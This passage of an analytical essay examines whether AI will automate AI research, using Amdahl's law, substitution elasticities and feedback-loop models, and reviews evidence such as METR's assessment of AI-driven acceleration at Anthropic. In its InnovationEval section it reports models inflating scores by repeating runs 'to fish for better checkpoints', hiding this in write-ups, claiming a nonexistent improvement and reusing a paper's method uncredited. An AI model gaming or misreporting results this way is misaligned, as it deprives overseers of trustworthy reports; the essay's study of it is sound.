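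AI research also faces fewer regulatory barriers to automation than some other work. Nobody needs a licence to do it, and no law requires a qualified human to sign off an experiment as a radiologist might have to sign a report. In other fields, the people whose work AI would take over can also make automation harder. *AI development as the first fully-automated job* explains why its author no longer assumes that AI development will be the last job to be automated. The author had reasoned that AI could automate everything else once it could develop itself. But AI needs a great deal of data from each field, and workers who fear for their jobs may be slow to provide it. AI developers constantly automate parts of their own work, which they know better than any other field.

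AI companies have the code, the records of past experiments and the experts to judge whether a model has done AI research well. They also have a reason to automate their own research first, because improving it helps with everything they do later. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* claims that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate just one job, AI research, and does other things mainly to raise capital or earn money. It says this is why coding agents were basically the only competent agents in 2025.

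Coding agents are ambiguous evidence, however, because customers will pay for them, so a company that cared only about revenue might also have built them first. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that people overrate the chance of AI companies keeping their best models to themselves, since the companies have to raise another $20 billion a year and show investors growing revenue. Erdil and Barnett likewise think AI companies will make more money from automating ordinary office work than from building brilliant assistants for scientists.

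A researcher at one AI company noted that these companies know far less about every other field than about AI, and concluded that they also have a strong incentive to sell their models to people who know those fields. Banks and law firms could then automate their own work while the AI companies automated theirs.

### What each order implies

The dispute is easier to settle if one specifies how much other work AI has to master before AI research. Suppose that AI masters one kind of work after another. If the work it masters before AI research accounts for more than half of all wages, AI meets the criterion first; otherwise, it masters AI research first.

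Counting physical work can change whether AI meets the criterion before it masters AI research. Suppose physical work earns 40 percent of all wages and desk work earns 60 percent, and that AI masters AI research before any physical work. To meet the criterion first, AI would have to master desk work earning more than 50 percent of all wages, which is over five-sixths of desk work, before it could do AI research. If it has mastered only two-thirds of desk work by then, it has reached 40 percent of all wages, and it masters AI research first. METR's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. If the criterion leaves it out too, the same AI has reached 67 percent and meets the criterion first.

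These proportions are invented, but they show that Erdil and Barnett could be right about most office jobs and still wrong about most paid work. If physical work counts, AI research seems likely to be automated before the criterion is met, because it involves little physical work and the companies have strong reasons to automate it. The order is much less certain if only desk work counts, because AI could handle many routine office tasks before it became good at choosing experiments.

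If Erdil and Barnett are right that AI will outperform people at most valuable work before it automates AI research, then meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient for automating the research. There would also be plenty of warning. Erdil and Barnett expect several highly disruptive waves of automation that displace many workers and profoundly change public opinion before AI causes explosive economic or technological progress.

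If AI becomes able to do AI research before most other valuable work, such as accounting, driving and nursing, then it will already have that ability when it meets the criterion. It will probably have taken over the research by then, since AI companies are likely to act quickly. Inferring from the criterion that AI research can be automated would then be correct, but too late to be useful as a forecast. The automated research might even be the reason that AI learned to do the other work.

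Outsiders could also miss the automation of AI research because AI companies kept it private. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected the companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. If the companies kept these models internal, tests of public models would understate what the best models could do.

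### The four combinations

Neither the criterion nor the automation of AI research strictly implies the other, so four combinations are possible. In the table, the criterion refers to what AI can do, including physical work, while automation means that AI has actually taken over the research.

| | People still do essential parts of AI research | AI has taken over AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does not outperform people at most valuable work** | Models write code and draft documents, but people choose the experiments and do most physical work | Models run a company's research but can't wire a house or nurse a patient |
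| **AI outperforms people at most valuable work** | Models and robots can do most office work, driving and warehouse work, but not choose experiments well | Models do the research and can also do most other jobs, including many physical ones |

When neither statement is true, AI can still be very useful. A programmer might finish in a day what used to take her a week, and a lawyer might have a first draft in minutes. Both would still decide what to do and whether the result was good enough.

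It is easiest to imagine AI meeting the criterion without taking over AI research if progress comes from training on one occupation after another. AI could then drive most lorries, answer most customers and prepare most accounts better than people do, because those jobs offer many examples and clear signs of failure. A few thousand people at AI companies would still choose which experiments to run. The economy might change enormously while AI improved no faster than before. The result would be the same if AI could do the research but a law or company rule reserved it for people.

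Conversely, AI could take over AI research inside a single company without meeting the criterion. The company's models would design experiments, run them and train their successors, while builders, nurses and most office workers carried on much as before. The company would still need people to make its chips and maintain its data centres. This might not last long if, as Cotra expects, the AI produced by automated research learns other work quickly, although physical work would still require enough robots.

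AI could meet the criterion and automate AI research in either order, learning ordinary jobs first or research first. But if the work of building AI includes production, AI could hardly take over all of it without meeting the criterion. Planned Obsolescence argues that AI and robots able to do all of AI production better without people than with them would also outperform people at practically any physical task with a measurable result. There would then be few paid jobs they couldn't do, apart from those where customers specifically want a human.

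## From automated research tasks to faster AI progress

An AI company can automate most of its research tasks and still improve its models only a few times faster than before. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 80 hours' worth of it ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 hours, but people still need 20 hours for the rest. The whole project takes 28 hours, so the company gets through about 3.6 projects in the time it used to spend on one. In general, if people keep a share s of the work and the rest goes k times as fast, the gain is

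1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

This formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. With s = 0.2, the gain can never exceed 5, because the 20 hours of human work remain even if AI does its part instantly. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the gain from 3.6 to only 4.8, while halving the human share to 0.1 at the same AI speed raises it from 3.6 to 5.3. Once AI is fast, a company gains more from automating a task that people still do than from speeding up the tasks already automated.

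The formula assumes that people wait while AI works. If they start on another project instead, the company may get close to a fivefold gain sooner, but it can't exceed that, since every project still takes 20 hours of somebody's time.

Slow machines can hold up research just as slow people can. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a training run can take three months or more. If a company needs a year to develop a new model, and three months of that is the training run, then doing everything else ten times as fast shortens the year to 3.9 months. Speeding up the other work even more can't bring the total below three months. The company might get around this limit by improving a finished model further or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either can go.

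Writing for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that the history of research is consistent with this view. Software libraries and laboratory machines have replaced much of what researchers used to do by hand, and science did not suddenly speed up. This history is weaker evidence about what happens when the human share of the work gets close to zero, because those tools left nearly all of the thinking to people.

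### More researchers on the same chips

A company could fill its data centre with artificial researchers, but it would also need chips for their experiments. How far extra labour can make up for scarce chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. This is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs would increase its number of chips per researcher if researchers became 1 percent more expensive relative to chips. The elasticity between drivers and lorries is 0 for a haulage firm that needs one driver per lorry, whatever drivers earn.

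Economists usually put the elasticity, σ, into a standard formula. Let K be the chips, L the research labour and Y the research output, and set all three to 1 today. With equal weights on the two inputs,

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Now keep the chips at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

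For σ = 0.7, the ceiling is 2^2.33, or about 5, so unlimited research labour on a fixed stock of chips would raise research output about fivefold at most. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL), which has no ceiling, and there is also none if σ is above 1.

The table shows research output as a multiple of today's, assuming no new chips. The 900-fold increase in labour is what Davidson and Houlden assumed for fully automated research.

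| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 16 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the results all lie between 1.8 and 4.3, and neighbouring rows would be hard to tell apart in practice. The range widens to between 2 and 240 with 900 times the labour. A company may therefore learn little from moderately useful AI about what fully automated research would do.

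The figure of 0.7 comes from manufacturing. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett cite Oberfield and Raval's estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories. They conclude that with an elasticity this low, a software-only acceleration would die out before AI had become even ten times as efficient. They offer the number only as an example and say they know of no good estimate for AI research. The ceiling alone is also not enough to support their conclusion, because it limits the speed of progress but not the total amount. A company working at five times today's pace would still make ten years' progress in two, unless further improvements became harder to find.

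In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives several reasons for not applying the factory figure to AI. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Finally, when researchers make algorithms twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, which a factory can't do with its machines.

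Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling on the speed-up at 32-fold or higher. He inferred this range partly from the ceiling it implies, since he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. That is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could reject it. Even with a ceiling this high, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI companies could raise their effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

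The standard formula treats researchers and computing power alike, so an elasticity of 0.7 implies that today's researchers with unlimited chips would also be only about five times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that computing power has grown far faster than research staff for over a decade and companies still pay enormous sums for more of it. The low elasticity could still be right if the scarce input is the number of large experiments a company can run. These experiments grow along with the company's main models, so a company with a thousand times the chips may be able to run no more of them than before.

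Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two approaches to estimate how easily labour can replace computing. They collected figures on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. From how strongly each company responded by using more computing per employee, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, labour can easily make up for scarce chips.

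They then measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. Each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and companies were spending a larger share of their budgets on them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a company would gain nothing from adding researchers unless it also ran more large experiments.

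The data can't settle which version is right. For lack of anything better, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is fragile too. When they calculated the price of computing differently, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of 1. (The ceiling at 0.89 is about 300, so a company might not notice it for a long time.)

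Davidson objects that progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero but a weaker one against a value like 0.7, since the companies were hiring quickly and the extra people could have made up for part of the loss. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing mixed, and say the central unknown is whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models.

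### Diminishing returns and the software feedback loop

Research also gets harder as it goes on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two of AI's easy gains, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Researchers can't make these discoveries again, and if each improvement takes more work than the last, a company with a fixed staff will progress more slowly.

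Automated research could offset this through the software feedback loop, in which better AI does better AI research on the same chips. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on what economists call r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort improves the software by more than is needed to double the effort again, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI keeps getting better.

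Chan and colleagues write this as an equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, and twice as good an AI amounts to twice as much labour, E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is r.

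They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling of A then makes growth 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings take about nine years.

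The estimates of r are too uncertain to show which of these cases holds. The central values for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend well below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some gains attributed to better software may have needed more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Most of the estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low.

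Even with r below 1, automation could speed up progress sharply at first, when a company suddenly has far more research labour. This initial jump is the main reason Davidson and Houlden's simulations show fast progress in the first year. Holding chips constant, Davidson and Houlden find that progress over the year could easily average more than three times its recent pace, and perhaps more than ten times, though not thirty without a new paradigm.

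Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of producing accelerating progress by itself, with r around 1. It gives the hardware loops higher chances, about 65 percent for the chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and about 80 percent for the chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. The estimate for chip production is highest because doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in robot technology then pushes r above 1.

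The loops reinforce one another, and Forethought adds their values of r. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology 0.5, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could. Forethought puts the probability that progress accelerates at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 percent for all three loops. These are rough judgments that leave out regulation and any decision to slow down. Progress can also accelerate without being fast. If AI and robots doubled the number of chip factories in five years and then doubled it again in four, that would count as acceleration.

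All these calculations start from full automation. Tadepalli instead asks what happens while people still do some of the tasks. If they keep a share s of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

times its original level, where σ is now the elasticity between research tasks. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's ceiling of 1/s. If a laboratory can partly make up for scarce human work, say by choosing experiments less carefully and running more of them, the ceiling is much higher. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 and a human share of 20 percent, it is about 62 instead of 5.

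For the loop to sustain itself, AI must therefore take over new tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling, and become efficient enough to supply the labour needed to reach it. A company whose AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient would only spread the same chips over more work.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. The loop needs both to at least double. In his simulations, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time, but he warns against reading this as a probability because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs, which suggests that the tasks left to humans could be the smaller obstacle.

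That result depends on how he measures the tasks AI can't yet do. He assumes that an AI able to do tasks of a certain length can do all shorter ones, and he takes the lengths from 96 tasks that METR uses to test models. But deciding which experiment should get the chips may take a person only an hour and still be among the last things AI learns to do. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the feedback loop first.

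### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some evidence of how large the effect is now. It reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate Anthropic's researcher uplift from a similar figure. Researcher uplift is the factor by which everyone would have to speed up, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it.

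Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and that AI helps only with the coding. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of code times the square root of other work. Eight times the code and the same amount of other work then give

√8 ≈ 2.8

times the research output.

This hardly depends on whether code can substitute for other work, because researchers who want to get the most done will shift their time. The table applies Kwa's more general model, with code output multiplied by eight in every row.

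| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for code output to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. At an elasticity of substitution of 0, no speed-up could explain the rise, because Amdahl's law would apply with s = 0.5 and neither research output nor code could more than double. So if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, researchers' mix of tasks can't have been fixed.

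But each line may well be worth less. AI often writes longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's middle figure of 1.83 reduces the increase from 8-fold to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2.1. People also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as an extra chart or a tool they use once. If code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6.

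The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. They may spend too much time coding because it has become more fun or because managers count lines of code. Some of the new code may go into products for customers, which helps the company but doesn't advance its research.

The estimate also depends on how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. If it was only a third, eight times as much code gives an uplift of exactly 2 in the simplest model, before any correction for quality. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' productivity at Anthropic, and adds that others at METR disagree. AI may also help with other work, which would raise the figure. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable, and the code count can't narrow that range much further.

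AI progress also speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because their experiments still need chips. Kwa uses a rough formula in which the pace of progress scales with researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, with no extra chips, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

### What nobody has measured

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how much AI would have to raise research productivity for the software loop to sustain itself today. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI's abilities to better algorithms. The loop accelerates if the product exceeds 1. They put the return to research effort at about 1 and the response of AI's abilities to better algorithms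 at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The response of research effort to better AI therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Leading models had gained about 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to 9 percent per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstates the gain. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points had each raised productivity by 3 percent, the last eight would have each raised it by about 15 percent, and the loop would already be close to sustaining itself.

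It isn't clear what the staff meant by fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one reading, that the gain is worth as much to the company as having each technical employee do four hours' work in one. Someone who finishes a particular coding task four times as fast might also report a fourfold gain in a survey, though the company gains far less.

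Better surveys would help, but several of the other quantities are known only inside the companies, if at all. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, as opposed to human salaries and experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting share, readers cannot tell whether it rose from, say, 0.001 to 0.1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent.

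Published estimates of how fast algorithms become more efficient range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they measure different things and partly because companies have disclosed little about their training runs since 2024. In Tadepalli's model, knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

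Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between researchers and experiments. A company could do so by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could at least ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

The human share in Amdahl's law may be the hardest term to estimate. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but according to Tadepalli it has published only the totals. Even the full list would show what people do now, which may be more than the work requires. If researchers spend a fifth of their time checking AI's results, that caps the speedup at fivefold only if the checking needs that much time. They may be doing it out of habit, or because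 nobody has yet tried leaving it to another AI.

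## How far AI already does and speeds up AI research

One way to test how much AI research still needs people is to have AI do a project without them. Outside groups have done this with single projects for a few thousand dollars each. No AI company has announced doing it with all of its research, so the evidence about whole companies is mostly about how much faster they improve their models when people and AI work together.

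### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI gave models a complete research project in a test called InnovationEval. The models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes during post-training, the stage that follows the main training run.

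OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one AI chip for 125 days. They had a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out what Sol had gained by repeating runs, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model reported one.

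Repeating runs can make a useless method look good because chance in training gives each run of the same method a slightly different score. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company using these models as researchers would have to check all their results, which would take up some of the time saved.

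Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished writing up the test. They had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, so they no longer had to invent the method, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The older Fable 5 also fell short of SDPO when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

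The test's main weakness is that it compares AI with a single human success. People publish the ideas that worked, and most researchers who spent 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a new training method would probably not find one as good as SDPO. If one serious human attempt in ten succeeded, an AI as good as people would still fail twice in a row 81 percent of the time. The failures of the models with knowledge of the paper are more informative, because implementing a published method is an ordinary part of a researcher's job, though people often fail at that too.

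The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result when it had agents improve a score step by step without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something already in the literature. But the models differed a great deal in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, so poor judgment is less likely to be a fixed limit of such systems.

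AI does better when it can apply existing methods. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that reached 15 percent in Epoch AI's test, autonomously post-trained a smaller OpenAI model called Luna from a fairly vague prompt. AI companies need a lot of this kind of work, so a model can be very useful to them without inventing anything.

### Answering an open question

In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents a less clearly defined task, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. The agents then tried to answer the questions without seeing the papers. The researchers call this a "shadow evaluation". Its main advantages are that the agents can't have learned the answers in training or find them online, and that the people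 who judge the results have spent months on the same questions.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, separate credits for chips, and web access. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. A reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

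The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, set up the chips, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers without help. Their judgment was much worse. They proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course much afterwards. They also reviewed their own drafts with AI tools, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed.

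The two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, although their instructions encouraged them to use the money, and one declared itself finished seven hours early. AI companies use far more computing power than these agents had, but a larger budget would not have helped agents that behaved like this. A company might be able to train the same models to behave differently and so get better results.

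Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Hiding who wrote the submissions would not fully solve this, because the reviewers would still recognise their own research question. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra showed the same failures, so they weren't limited to one company's model. They may be less common in newer models, since Opus 4.8 completed only about half as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as Fable 5, which is no longer Anthropic's best model.

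### METR at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up research across a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published their conclusions on November 5. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

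METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the models gain in one year what used to take nearly two.

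That interval reflects uncertainty within one method of calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave METR results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR had two possible explanations for this lower result. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, making later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide.

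The acceleration is hard to see from outside because some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

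The index covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a checkable result, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematical problem. METR warned that it may therefore exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. For example, a model's score could start rising twice as fast while its ability to choose experiments improved no faster than before. METR also thought that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. On the other hand, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects, and some growth rates had risen further just before METR finished.

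### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, though other factors unrelated to automation could have contributed. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

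If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then without that contribution the pace would be 1.2. AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total acceleration, the same calculation gives about 1.2, and with its upper figure of 3 it gives about 2.1. The 80 percent is itself a guess, so the real uncertainty is wider.

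Most of this effect comes from AI that assists researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous AI work contributed less, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

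Anthropic also said in June, according to The Decoder, that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. This is compatible with METR's finding if the few decisions that people still make matter most. For example, a researcher might let AI choose the settings for 95 experiments and make only five decisions herself, including the decision to abandon the whole approach.

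METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, chips or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, the acceleration could continue or increase. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic provided more detail, and it had little confidence in its final conclusion.

### The missing evidence

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. thezvi quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

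McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, though secrecy also helps Anthropic against its competitors. Anthropic's incentives don't clearly favour a high or a low estimate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress, but its chief executive had just called for the whole industry to slow down.

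METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because, according to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. People often find the effect they are looking for, but METR's staff seem to have changed their minds. It would still be much better if a second group could examine the same data.

METR's access allowed it to be more accurate than Anthropic's earlier public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI of less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor might plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

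The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible, so a technically true statement in the public version would have given readers the wrong impression. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

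### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff describe a far larger effect than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

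A few very high answers can also make an average misleading. If nine people in ten answer 4 and the tenth answers 84, the average is 12. A survey about Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, showed a similar but smaller effect. A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong quotes a median reported gain of 2 among heavy users, but a mean of over 3.

Even if every answer were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, making half of the work 12 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.8 times as fast. Employees may well answer with the tasks in mind for which they use AI most. Chips limit the effect further. Under Kwa's rough formula, a genuine twelvefold uplift with no extra chips would multiply the pace of progress by

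12^0.55 ≈ 3.9.

Applied in reverse, the formula converts an AI contribution of 1.7 to the pace of progress into an uplift of about 2.5. This is within the range of 1.5 to 3 estimated from Anthropic's code output, and between a fifth and a fourth of what the staff reported. The formula is crude, but the pace of progress and the code output are rather different kinds of evidence, and they give similar answers.

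Other estimates of the speed-up are also far below 12. In early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

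| Estimate | What it refers to | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on Opus 4.5, quoted by wunan | Productivity as heavy users reported it | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | Speed of research engineering at two companies | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's survey on Mythos | Productivity as staff reported it | 4 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Researcher uplift from coding agents | More than 2 |
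| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Productivity as staff reported it | About 12 |
| METR, October 2026 | Pace of progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 |

### Why people misjudge their own speed

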